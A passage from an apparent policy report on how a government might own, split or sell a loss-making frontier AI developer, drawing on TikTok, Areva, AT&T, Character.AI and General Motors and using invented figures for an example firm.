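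China hasn't merged its developers into one project either. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others compete, and several release their model weights for free. The state can steer them through 1% shareholdings, Communist Party committees inside companies and a 2017 law that requires organisations to assist intelligence work. In 2025 *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The Chinese government therefore has more control over its developers than most governments have over theirs, though it formally owns little of them.

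### Is ownership worth it?

Security is the strongest reason for taking over a developer. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence agencies to watch for spies. But a conservator or a government with powers like those over British Steel could do most of this without buying the shares. States also lose files, even from agencies with some of the best security in the world. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which had no way to retrieve the copies. Other attackers built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that shut down computers in British hospitals.

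A single owner could also end the race between domestic developers. Suppose five firms like the example firm each spend $24 billion a year on training compute, $120 billion in all. A merged project could spend $60 billion, two and a half times as much as any one of them, and the other $60 billion could go to safety work or be saved. The official in charge could order a pause without worrying that a domestic rival would carry on, but could also order the project to go faster. And if the project's approach failed, no other domestic team would be trying a different one.

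Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this trade-off in their 2024 essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. They doubted that a merger would clearly reduce racing or improve security, and worried most about the power it would give to whoever ran the project. The Anthropic case illustrates that concern. According to the California court, officials used a security law to punish Anthropic for criticising them. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to remove its restrictions and could sue. The head of a state-owned laboratory who refused the same order would probably lose their job, and the public might never hear about it.

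Outsiders would also know less about a state-run developer. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's costs comes from its share-sale filing, and a state project wouldn't publish one. It would probably classify its safety tests too. Congress or Parliament could appoint inspectors with security clearance, but independent researchers and rival companies, who now find many of the faults in released models, would have little to examine.

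The public benefit of ownership is harder to judge. A government that owns the developer can give hospitals and schools a cheap service without negotiating for it, and it keeps any profit but also covers any losses. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every major technological revolution has brought demands for central control in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. That history is a reason for caution, though governments did keep control of one such technology, nuclear weapons.

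Foreign customers and governments would react too. Marcus, quoted in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), predicts that nobody abroad will trust a developer partly owned by the US government, and compares this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. If the example firm earned 40% of its revenue abroad and lost half of that, it would lose $6 billion a year, a fifth of its total revenue. Rival states might also resort to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country could provoke this by secretly trying to build an overwhelming lead.

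A project owned by several allied countries might reassure some of those customers. Hadshar and Will MacAskill have proposed Intelsat as a model. Eleven countries founded that satellite network in 1964, and the United States held a majority of the investment at first. Urenco is a closer comparison because its most valuable assets included secret designs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium, and the three governments still share control of the technology. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, copied the centrifuge designs within a few years and took them to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb.

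## Splitting the firm

Splitting an AI developer can leave two companies guarding the same secrets, each with fewer people to do it. Even a single company can fail to protect its secrets. Three governments oversaw the uranium enrichment company Urenco, and a copy of its secret centrifuge designs still reached Pakistan.

A government that controls a developer can split it by partition, dividing its assets, staff, contracts and debts between two or more successors. A legislature can also order structural separation, which bars one owner from holding two specified lines of business and requires companies to sell what they can no longer own. In both cases, each successor will need things that went to another.

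### Where to cut

| Cut | What each successor receives | What it must buy from the other | Risk that rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models from data centres** | The model company gets the weights, researchers and customers; the data-centre company gets the buildings, chips and power contracts | The model company buys computing; the data-centre company needs its custom | A price dispute or a supplier's bankruptcy stops the models |
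| **Training from customer services** | The training arm gets the researchers, unreleased models and training contracts; the service arm gets the customers, product staff and the right to run current models | The service arm buys new models; the training arm buys records of how models fail in use | The training arm runs out of money, and the service arm's models go out of date |
| **Defence work from commercial work** | The defence arm gets the vetted staff, military contracts and a copy of the weights; the commercial arm gets the rest | The defence arm buys new models and repairs | There are more copies to guard, and the military copy may lose its safeguards |
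| **Safety functions from everything else** | The safety body gets the testers, monitors and incident staff; the commercial company gets the models and customers | The safety body needs computer time and customer traffic; the commercial company buys testing and monitoring | Misuse goes unnoticed if the two companies fall out over access or payment |

The example firm rents all its computers, so its models and the data centres it uses already have different owners. Separating models from data centres would change much more at Google, which trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs.

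Training and customer services exchange work every day, even though they look separate on an organisation chart. When a user finds a way round a model's safeguards, the service staff notice it and the training staff fix it, which might take an afternoon inside one company. If the firm were split, the two companies would need a contract that settles how fast the training company must respond, who pays, and whether it may read the customer's conversation. If privacy promises prevented it from reading conversations, it would have to improve its models without seeing how they fail.

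A defence arm is easier to separate, since the Pentagon already ran Claude on its own systems. Funding is the larger obstacle, because Anthropic's whole agreement with the Pentagon would pay for only about three days of the example firm's training compute. The arm would have to buy each new model from the commercial company unless the armed forces paid for training themselves.

Separating all the safety functions from the firm would do the most damage, because they are so closely tied to the business. Separating only some of them makes more sense. Testers and the people who guard the weights could work for a separate body, because they need access to the model but not to the customers. The people who monitor misuse should stay with whoever serves the public.

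### Two companies with the same weights

A government that splits an AI developer in two can give both successors the complete model, unlike a railway's locomotives, because copying it costs almost nothing. This avoids the hardest argument in the negotiation, over who gets the model, but it also means the two companies will sell an identical product from the first day. If they compete on price, their combined revenue will probably be lower than the old firm's.

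A split also doubles the security work. Suppose each successor has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is almost 4% a year. The real increase could be larger, because the old security team would have to cover two companies. If each successor served customers from 20 data centres, as the example firm might, guards would have 40 sites to protect.

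An order to withdraw a dangerous model would have to cover both successors and any outsider with its own licence to the model, such as the one Microsoft has for OpenAI's models. Monitoring would also be harder, because a user banned by one successor could open an account with the other, or divide a suspicious project between them so that neither saw enough to worry about. The successors could share lists of banned accounts, but competition lawyers are wary of rivals exchanging customer information, so the law that orders the split should expressly allow it.

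A single custodian could avoid some of this. It would own the weights, hold the encryption keys, and license each successor to run the model on machines it controlled. The model would have one security team and one place to send a shutdown order. At the $400 million a year assumed for guarding the example firm's files, the custodian would cost about 1.3% of the firm's revenue. But a mistake by the custodian would stop both companies at once, and its staff would have to run a live service, which is harder than storing files.

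With hosted access, one successor keeps the weights and the other sends its customers' questions to the first. This creates no new copies of the weights, but the second company depends on a competitor for its product. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Asad Ramzanali recalls that Anthropic cut off the second-largest independent provider of AI coding tools from its models while selling its own coding tool. Anthropic had its reasons, he says, but a supplier that competes with its customers has little incentive to help them. He favours a non-discrimination rule for such cases, and hosted access after a split would need one.

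The successors could also train separate models. If the example firm's flagship used a third of a year's training compute, training a second one from scratch would cost another $8 billion and take many months. Retraining a copy of the existing model would be far cheaper, but both companies would then have held the original.

Hosted access or a custodian seems worth the trouble for a model that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack. The government could let both successors have an older model if free models already match it.

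### TikTok's algorithm

TikTok's American business was split in this way in January 2026. The disputed asset was its recommendation algorithm, the software that picks the videos each user sees. American politicians feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to influence what Americans watched and to collect their data. A 2024 law banned the app unless ByteDance gave up its US operations. According to *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the split had to rule out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

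TikTok told a court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. Ballou (2026) quotes that statement in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, part of a lawsuit against the eventual deal. President Trump put off enforcing the 2024 law five times, and on 22 January 2026 a new company took over part of TikTok's American business. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists the new company's owners. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each, ByteDance holds 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest. ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the law counts a company as under foreign control.

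Control of the algorithm and the business around it is divided as follows:

- ByteDance keeps the intellectual property and licenses it to the joint venture for a fee. Trivium China (2026) takes this from a December memo by TikTok's chief executive, and notes that the January announcement left the ownership unclear.
- Oracle stores the working copy in its American cloud and helps to check the code.
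- The joint venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data, and decides which videos to remove.
- TikTok's global business still runs advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and keeps the American app compatible with the one used elsewhere.

The licence may explain the low price. Vice President Vance valued the deal at $14 billion, while many analysts had estimated $35 billion to $50 billion. Fortune (2025) argued that ByteDance would accept so little only if a licence fee brought it profits later. The finished deal also resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier (Fortune, 2026).

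How much control ByteDance has given up over the algorithm depends on the terms of the licence. In a letter to the venture in May, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would continue to supervise it. A split AI developer would face the same choice. The successor would be independent at once if it received a single copy, but its model would be out of date within months. Regular updates would keep the model competitive but leave the successor tied to the original company.

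Updates are also hard to check. Markey cites an estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. He describes a malicious change hidden in an urgent security fix, which the venture would have to install unchecked or leave users exposed while it reviewed the code. An AI model would be harder to review, because reviewers can't read weights line by line as they can code. They would have to test the model's behavior and could miss problems their tests didn't cover.

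The software moved faster than the staff and tools that support it. Ballou's clients are a former TikTok employee and investors in TikTok's competitors. They allege that the venture still uses ByteDance's engineers, lawyers and office software, and that its data scientists need help from ByteDance staff, including some in China, to search American users' data. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) reports that a Politico investigation in October also found American staff working regularly with ByteDance teams and using ByteDance's messaging app. Politico presented no proof that the Chinese authorities had access to American data or controlled the recommendations.

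The US government has accepted the separation. The Justice Department concluded in July that the venture was independent, relying heavily on a letter from the venture's own chief lawyer. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) allowed federal employees to use TikTok on government devices again. Semafor's *TikTok’s deal to divest US operations fails to satisfy China hawks* reports critics' fears that the licence leaves the app open to manipulation, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank, thinks the licence may put the venture in breach of the 2024 law. TikTok pulled out of a congressional session in August. Kommersant's *The Information* reports that it is due at a House committee's round table on 15 December.

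The Justice Department held that ByteDance had not "developed" the current American app, because the venture was retraining the algorithm. If lawyers applied that reasoning to AI, a successor could lightly retrain a copy of a dangerous model and claim to have developed a new one that the old restrictions didn't cover. A partition order should therefore apply to every model derived from the original weights.

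### Where the loss goes

The example firm loses $24 billion a year. Suppose the government separates training from customer services and divides the $12 billion of staff and other costs equally between the two.

| Example firm (invented), a year | Service arm | Training arm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30bn | None | $30bn |
| Compute | $18bn | $24bn | $42bn |
| Staff and other costs | $6bn | $6bn | $12bn |
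| Result | Keeps $6bn | Needs $30bn | $24bn short |

The service arm is now a profitable company. But even if it pays its entire $6 billion profit to the training arm for new models, the training arm is still $24 billion short, the same amount the undivided firm was losing. A second security team would widen the gap by $400 million a year.

To break even, the training arm would need five customers like this service arm, each paying it their entire profit. The service arm would not stay profitable for long without new models. If its revenue fell by 3% a month as its current models aged, and its costs stayed the same, it would be losing money by the eighth month.

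The licence fee that the service arm pays the training arm determines which successor looks healthy, so officials who set it also decide whose creditors get paid. If the service arm pays nothing, it keeps $6 billion a year and the training arm's creditors bear the whole loss. If it pays $6 billion, it only breaks even, and its own lenders have less protection. The lenders with security over all the firm's assets would have to agree to the division, or a court would have to overrule them.

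A split can still be worthwhile. It lets the service arm find a lender or buyer on its own merits, and lets the government decide separately how much training to fund. It might fund half the present amount, or none. If the firm stays whole, money meant to keep a hospital's AI service running could easily end up paying for a new frontier model.

### Areva's reactors and its liabilities

France used a split in this way to rescue Areva, a nuclear group in which the state and public bodies held nearly 87% of the shares. Areva mined and enriched uranium, reprocessed spent fuel and built reactors. In 2003 Areva and its partner Siemens agreed to build a reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland for a fixed price of about €3 billion. The project ran years late and billions over budget. Areva had also overpaid for uranium mines, and orders dried up after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It lost €4.8 billion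 in 2014.

The rescue plan, which the government began to set out in 2015, divided the group into three:

- The reactor business, later called Framatome, went to EDF, the state-controlled electricity company. At the end of 2017 EDF bought 75.5% of it for about €1.9 billion, and two other companies took the rest.
- The uranium and fuel business became a separate company, now called Orano. The state put in €2.5 billion, and two Japanese companies added €500 million.
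- The old parent company, Areva SA, kept the Finnish contract and other liabilities that EDF refused to take. The state put another €2 billion into it.

The state was on both sides of the sale because it owned most of EDF, the buyer. In 2017 it bought €3 billion of new EDF shares to strengthen the company's finances. The split put the reactor engineers under a stronger owner, but taxpayers still paid for the old losses.

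In January 2017 the European Commission approved the state's €4.5 billion on condition that EDF's purchase of the reactor business received merger clearance and that the French nuclear safety authority reached a favourable conclusion about the reactor vessel at Flamanville in Normandy. Parts of that vessel, forged at an Areva plant, contained too much carbon, which can make steel brittle. The rescue plan depended on the sale, and EDF could have withdrawn if the authority had rejected the vessel.

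The merger clearance came in May 2017, and a favourable draft opinion on the vessel followed in June. The state paid in July. In October the safety authority confirmed that the vessel could go into service, but wanted its lid replaced by the end of 2024. Areva could wait because the Commission had also allowed the state to lend it €3.3 billion. The example firm would lose about $12 billion during a six-month wait, so it would need a much larger loan to get through it.

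A safety finding works well as a condition on public money when it concerns one object and an agreed test. The Flamanville reactor vessel didn't change while inspectors studied it, but an AI developer might replace its model twice in the same period. The condition would therefore have to name the version tested and require new tests before the money could support another version.

The Finnish customer, TVO, worried that Areva SA would no longer have the money or engineers to finish its plant, since the reactor business was leaving the group. In March 2018 the Areva companies and Siemens agreed to pay TVO €450 million and to set money aside to complete the work. Regular production began only in April 2023, some 14 years late, and the company that kept the liabilities had to stay in operation for years after the split.

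Splitting an AI developer could leave behind a company responsible for retired models that still needed guarding, or for damage those models had caused. That company would have no revenue, and its best engineers would have left for the successor companies. The government would have to fund it for as long as the risk lasted and give it the right to call on the successors' engineers.

### A Glass-Steagall Act for AI

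Some advocates want to split the whole industry, including companies in no financial trouble. In his paper on the aftermath of an AI crash, Ramzanali models his proposal on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the Wall Street crash. The Act forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to divide in two. Under his proposal, a company that develops AI models, or sells software that uses them, could not own data centres, cloud services, chip businesses or power plants. It could still buy computing from companies that did.

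He argues that common ownership weakens market discipline. A cloud company with shares in a developer has a reason to build data centres for it even when an independent supplier would find the risk too high. The developer gets money from its supplier without having to persuade other investors that its plans make sense. Enthusiasm for AI models then drives up spending on chips and buildings, and profits from older businesses such as search and online shopping pay for part of it. If the two companies had separate owners, the cloud company would have to decide whether it wanted one unprofitable customer to account for so much of its investment.

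The resulting sales would be very large. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip business, and Microsoft would have to spin off Azure. Amazon would have to separate its cloud division from its retail business, and the cloud division could not keep its shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia would have to sell dozens of investments. OpenAI would have to leave its data-centre joint ventures and sell its stakes in AMD and CoreWeave. SpaceX would have to either unwind its merger with xAI or give up its planned data centres in space.

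Ramzanali told The Capitol Forum that data centres and chips are fairly easy to separate from software. He gave Amazon as the simplest case, because some investors have for years wanted it to separate its cloud business. A browser, by contrast, may not make enough money to survive alone. He conceded that it may be too early to separate models from the applications built on them, since much of the innovation happens in products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code.

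The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, is willing to go further. Its options include:

- keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models
- making the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses
- keeping companies that make AI models out of other AI markets
- stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers

The third option would separate the models from the applications, whereas Ramzanali would keep them together for now. The institute also suggests fixed rules against companies favouring their own products, which would deal with part of the problem without a break-up.

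Both proposals rest on older competition arguments. In a talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali says that cloud companies have given developers they had invested in priority over other start-ups for scarce computing. He compares them to the American railways, which controlled 90% of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. In 1969 IBM, under pressure from antitrust cases, began selling software separately from its machines, which helped an independent software industry grow.

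The proposal would do little for the example firm, which already rents its computers. It could make a government rescue more likely, because it would ban investment by suppliers, which have been among the richest investors in frontier developers. The $50 billion that Amazon planned to invest in OpenAI would cover the example firm's losses for two years. Ramzanali would answer that this money hides the risk until it is too large to manage. He may be right over the long run, but banning supplier investment during a panic would remove one of the few private sources of money that could replace public funds. The ban would do less harm if Congress passed it in calmer times and gave companies several years to comply.

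### Joint engineering and research

A company that designs both chips and models can adjust each to the other, and its engineers can share plans they would hide from an outside supplier. After a split, the chip and model businesses would have to work together under a contract. They could still cooperate. Anthropic, for example, trains on chips that Amazon designed. But Amazon is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, so the example doesn't show how closely two unrelated companies would work together.

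Research that brings in no early income is more at risk. A model company without a parent like Alphabet to pay for such work would have to justify it to lenders, and safety research would compete for money with the next product. Ramzanali wants the government to keep funding AI research for public purposes if companies stop. There is reason to doubt that it would, since he also says that federal funding for non-defence research fell by 10% in one year, while China announced a 10% increase in its own.

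### AT&T, Bell Labs and Bellcore

The 1984 break-up of AT&T shows what can happen to shared research after a split. AT&T, with about a million employees, ran most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States. It made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric and did its research at Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor. The Justice Department sued in 1974, arguing that AT&T used its control of local lines to shut competitors out of long-distance calls and equipment. The two sides settled in January 1982, and the split took effect two years later.

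The settlement separated the local monopolies from the businesses that could face competition. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Its 22 local companies went to seven regional groups, which had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. The regional groups could not offer long-distance service across regions or make equipment.

The regional groups also needed research, so they jointly owned a new organisation, Bellcore, which took several thousand staff, many of them from Bell Labs. AT&T had to hand over enough people, systems and technical information for the local companies to work independently. Until September 1987 it also had to provide them with research and manufacturing support on request. Telephone exchanges lasted for decades, so three and a half years of help was enough for an orderly separation. A company split from an AI developer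 would need several new generations of models in that time.

Bell Labs had depended partly on a fee that the local companies paid out of their regulated revenue. After the 1984 breakup it had to rely on AT&T, whose share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to roughly half by the mid-1990s as customers moved to rivals. Long-distance prices fell too, though partly because regulators cut the charges for using local lines. Bell Labs went on doing important science for years. In 1996 AT&T put most of it into a new equipment company, Lucent, which nearly collapsed after the dot-com crash. Lucent's successor gave up basic physics research in 2008.

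The industry as a whole may have gained. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose after the break-up, mostly because of companies outside the old Bell System. Patents are an imperfect measure and don't capture the long-term science for which Bell Labs was famous. The comparison with AI is also limited because very few companies could replace a frontier laboratory that spends $24 billion a year on computing, whereas a small company in the 1980s could afford to invent a better modem. Both halves of AT&T could also cover their costs from the start, which the example firm's training arm could not do.

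The Defense Department had opposed the break-up because it wanted one company to call if an attack damaged the network. The settlement met part of that concern by requiring the regional companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies through a central organisation. Bellcore took on the job. In 1984 the government also opened a coordinating centre where its officials worked alongside staff from the telephone companies.

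Successors to an AI developer would need a similar joint centre. It could keep a list of every site that holds the weights, pass on warnings of theft, share the names of banned users, and simultaneously send both companies any order to withdraw a model. It would need staff around the clock and authority to act without first asking each company's lawyers. It would also need lasting funding. By the mid-1990s Bellcore's owners were preparing to compete with one another and had less reason to pay for a shared laboratory, and in 1997 they sold it to a defence contractor.

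## Selling the firm or its parts

A government that has funded, taken over or split a developer will usually want somebody else to own it eventually. The right buyer can bring money, computers and an experienced security team. But an auction reveals the firm's secrets to outside bidders, and it may determine who controls the models for years.

### From the package to the handover

A careful sale would go through seven steps:

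1. Define the package. The seller lists the models, contracts, data and teams on offer, and the debts that will stay behind.
2. Screen the bidders. Officials check who owns each one, where its money comes from and whether it could guard the weights, before it sees anything confidential.
3. Let the bidders inspect the models and records under supervision.
4. Choose a buyer, comparing security plans and certainty of payment as well as price.
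5. Obtain consents from the court, the regulators and the owners of any licensed data or software.
6. Transfer the business. The buyer's engineers take over the encryption keys and accounts at an agreed hour, so that nobody is unsure who is guarding the weights.
7. Check what the seller keeps. An inspector searches its servers, backups and laptops for remaining copies of the models.

The buyer has a commercial interest in the last step, because a copy left with the old company could end up with a competitor.

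Deciding what to include in a sale is harder for an AI developer than for a factory, because a developer can sell the same model more than once. Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026 and took an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for a non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. According to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*, the company kept its app running while it looked for a buyer for the service, and planned to close the app if it found none. The company was once valued at $2.5 billion, but its core team had left for Google. Dick (2026), in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value*, observes that the value of a failed AI company can depend on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it.

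A frontier developer might also raise more money by licensing its models to several customers than by selling them to one buyer. But every licensee that received the weights would hold another copy, so officials should limit such licences to older or less dangerous models.

### Letting bidders inspect the model

A bidder won't pay billions for a model it hasn't tested, but once it has the weights for testing, it no longer needs to buy them. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962. A confidentiality agreement helps only a little, because it lets the seller sue after a copy has leaked.

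Supervised testing avoids most of the problem, because the weights stay on the seller's machines while an independent laboratory runs each bidder's questions and reports the scores. Bidders should bring unpublished tests, since a model may have learned the answers to public ones during training. The laboratory also records a hash of the file it tested so the buyer can later confirm it received the same model.

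A rival might enter the auction just to collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. If a bidder asks 20,000 questions and gets 1,000 tokens back for each, it receives about 80 megabytes of text, or 1/25,000 the size of the example firm's flagship model. The bidder couldn't rebuild the weights from this text, but 20,000 good answers to difficult questions could be useful for training. The laboratory can reduce this risk by showing bidders the scores and only a small sample of the answers.

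Bidders will also want to meet the researchers, and a rival could use those meetings to recruit them. Sellers often make bidders promise not to hire their staff, but California courts have refused to enforce some such promises. It is safer to let only the last one or two bidders meet key people.

Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to buying failed AI companies, advises bidders to reconstruct where the training data came from. If the developer used copyrighted works without permission, a court's sale order may protect the buyer from claims over what the developer did, but probably not from claims over the buyer's own use of the model. The law is also unsettled on whether a model remains lawful to use if the owners of licensed training data withdraw their licences.

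Spencer Fane points out that a failed company's internal messages and engineering records can be valuable on their own because other developers want them as training data. A frontier developer's records would also describe its research techniques and security. Selling them separately from the models could give a competitor or a hostile state much of what the models' buyer had paid for.

### Section 363 sales

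An American developer in bankruptcy would probably sell its business under section 363 of the bankruptcy code. Companies usually leave Chapter 11 through a plan that creditors vote on, which can take years. A section 363 sale needs notice, a hearing and a judge's approval, but no creditor vote, so it can close within weeks. The seller normally starts with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for the auction, as Disney's offer did for Character.AI.

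The judge checks, among other things, that the sale is in the creditors' interest and that the buyer has acted in good faith, according to the legal handbook chapter *Use, Sale or Lease of Assets or Property*. The seller may prefer a lower bid if it is more certain to close. The seller could also argue that a buyer with weak security might never get regulatory approval. But section 363 doesn't require anyone to consider public safety for its own sake, so a government that wanted to influence the sale would need to attach conditions to its loan or have a separate power to block the transfer.

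A section 363 buyer can usually take the assets "free and clear" of the seller's debts and most claims against it. But licences the seller has already granted, such as Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, generally survive the sale, as Baker Donelson notes. Bloomberg Law's *So You Want to Sell (or Buy) A Company Under Section 363?* reports that some judges have recently limited free-and-clear sales, which may lead companies to use fast-track plans instead.

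### Transferring contracts under section 365

Section 365 lets a bankrupt firm transfer most contracts to a buyer, even if the contracts forbid it. Somebody has to pay what the firm owes under each contract, and the buyer has to show that it can perform. If the example firm were a month behind on payments for inference computing, a buyer that wanted to keep those contracts would have to pay $1.5 billion.

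Non-exclusive licences to patents and copyrighted works are the main exception, and courts use different tests to decide whether the bankrupt firm can even keep one for itself. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis list three:

| Test | Can the firm keep the licence without consent? | Courts that use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypothetical** | No, if the law would bar a transfer, even when nobody plans one | Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which include Delaware, Virginia, California and Florida |
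| **Actual** | Yes, if it doesn't plan to transfer the licence | First and Fifth Circuits, which include Massachusetts and Texas |
| **Footstar** | Yes, if the existing managers are still in charge; no, if a trustee has replaced them | The bankruptcy court in Manhattan |

Under all three tests, a buyer of the assets needs the licensor's consent. The choice of court matters more if the buyer takes new shares in the old company, which would remain the licence holder. In Texas, this might not need consent unless the licence has a change-of-ownership clause. In Delaware or California, the licensor could still refuse consent or charge heavily for it.

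### Mixed ownership and personal data

Ownership of a model can be unclear after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Chafetz and colleagues describe companies that fine-tune a model licensed from someone else. Such a company controls its own changes but may be unable to sell the resulting model without the original owner's permission.

A frontier developer has the opposite problem, because it owns the original model and its customers supply the data. Suppose a bank pays the example firm to fine-tune a copy of the flagship on the bank's fraud records. The bank owns the records and the firm owns the flagship, but they may not have agreed in their contract who owns the fine-tuned version. Some fine-tuning methods save the changes in a small separate file, which the firm could give to the bank. Others change weights throughout the model,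 so nobody can separate the two companies' contributions. The seller should settle ownership with each customer before the auction, or leave the disputed versions out of the package and have somebody guard them.

Personal data is subject to tighter rules. A bankrupt company can't sell it in breach of the privacy policy it had when it filed, unless the court approves the sale after a hearing and a report from a consumer privacy ombudsman. Jimerson Birr's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) explains that limits on how the data may be used can bind the buyer even after an approved sale.

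The genetic-testing company 23andMe tested these rules in 2025, when it sold the data of millions of customers to a nonprofit linked to its founder. The law firm Baker Donelson says the court held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale, but a one-line digest from the American Bankruptcy Institute says the company's privacy policies overrode the states' concerns about consent. These readings could both be right if the court applied the state laws but found that customers had already agreed to such a transfer.

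Users' conversations with a chatbot can be as private as genetic data. The simplest option is to leave the conversations out of the sale and delete them. But the buyer will need the list of banned accounts and the records of past misuse, or people the old firm caught could resume their misuse under the new owner.

### Who gets paid

Suppose a buyer's offer for the example firm would leave $25 billion after the costs of the sale. By then the firm has borrowed $3 billion to keep running in bankruptcy. Its cloud suppliers claim $40 billion for cancelled contracts, rather than the $50 billion in the earlier example, because they have found new customers for some of the machines.

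| Example firm (invented) | Owed | Paid | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender of the bankruptcy loan | $3bn | $3bn | $22bn |
| Secured lenders | $20bn | $20bn | $2bn |
| Cloud suppliers | $40bn | $2bn | Nothing |
| Shareholders | – | Nothing | Nothing |

The suppliers get five cents for each dollar they claimed. The price would have to exceed $63 billion before shareholders received anything.

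The secured lenders would be repaid in full at any price of $23 billion or more, so they have little reason to wait for a better bid. The suppliers would prefer a longer auction, because each extra $1 billion in the price would pay them another 2.5 cents on the dollar. But waiting can be expensive. If the firm kept training models for another three months and borrowed $6 billion more to cover its losses, a $25 billion price would leave the secured lenders only $16 billion, which is $4 billion less than they are owed.

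Safety conditions can affect the creditors just as unevenly. If a rule against moving the weights abroad reduced the best bid by $1 billion, the lenders would lose nothing and the suppliers would lose half their money. Officials should therefore announce their conditions before the auction, so that bidders account for them in their offers and no creditor can claim the government took away a higher one.

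Secured lenders can also bid with the debt they are owed instead of cash. If the best cash offer were $15 billion, they might prefer to repay the $3 billion loan and take the firm. Investment funds with no security experience could then own the model weights, so officials need to screen the lenders as well as outside bidders.

### The General Motors sale

The US government used a section 363 sale to rescue General Motors in 2009. A later appeals court opinion, reproduced in Motors Liquidation Company GUC Trust's *Form 8-K* (2016), describes how the sale worked. GM had lost more than $70 billion in a year and a half. It provided pensions to 500,000 retired workers and bought parts from more than 11,000 suppliers.

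Congress declined to help General Motors (GM), so in December 2008 President Bush lent the company $13.4 billion from a fund set up mainly for banks. GM had to produce a plan for becoming viable. In March 2009 President Obama rejected the plan, lent another $6 billion and gave GM sixty days to improve it. He also promised that the government would stand behind the warranties on GM's cars, because customers might not buy from a company that was about to go bankrupt.

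GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June and asked the court that day to approve a sale to a new company that the Treasury would mostly own. The judge heard more than 850 objections in three days and approved the sale on 5 July. The sale closed on 10 July, forty days after the filing. The government had prepared the deal in advance, including a 103-page draft agreement.

The new GM took over the carmaking business and agreed to honour the warranties and pay for accidents that happened after the sale. The old GM kept most of the debts, along with $1.175 billion in cash, some property and 10% of the new company's shares. It changed its name to Motors Liquidation Company and spent years settling claims. Unsecured creditors, owed about $32 billion, received shares in the new GM and warrants to buy more. The example firm's cloud suppliers might accept a similar offer, since a share in the firm's recovery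 could be worth more than five cents on the dollar.

Critics objected that the government had used a sale to decide which creditors did well, without the vote that a normal bankruptcy plan requires. The judge accepted that there was no time for a vote. An AI developer that was losing staff every week could also argue that it had no time for one.

The government put $49.5 billion into GM, about $30 billion of it after the bankruptcy filing, and at one point owned 60.8% of the new company. GM's shares returned to the stock market in November 2010 at $33 each. By the end of that year taxpayers had recovered $23.1 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury, which still held 500 million shares. It needed to sell them for about $53 each to break even.

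The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013. The shares had risen nearly 42% that year, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sells rest of GM stock* (2013) notes that the government might have made more by waiting. The Treasury ultimately lost $11.2 billion, including an $826 million claim on the old GM that it wrote off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers’ bill for GM bailout* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *GM bailout cost taxpayers $11.2 billion, report says* quotes a Treasury spokesman's reply that the aim was to save the industry, never to make a profit.

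### The ignition switches

GM's sale left claims for most earlier harm with the old company, including claims over a dangerous ignition switch. GM had approved the switch in 2002 even though it had never passed its tests. A bump from a driver's knee could turn the engine off at speed, which also disabled the power steering and the airbags. Engineers redesigned the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, and GM recalled no cars with the switch until February 2014. Lexis Legal News (2016) links the switches to at least 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

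When car owners sued, the new GM replied that the sale order had left their claims with the old GM. By then the old company had distributed about 90% of its shares and warrants in the new GM to other creditors. The disputed claims for financial losses alone were estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion.

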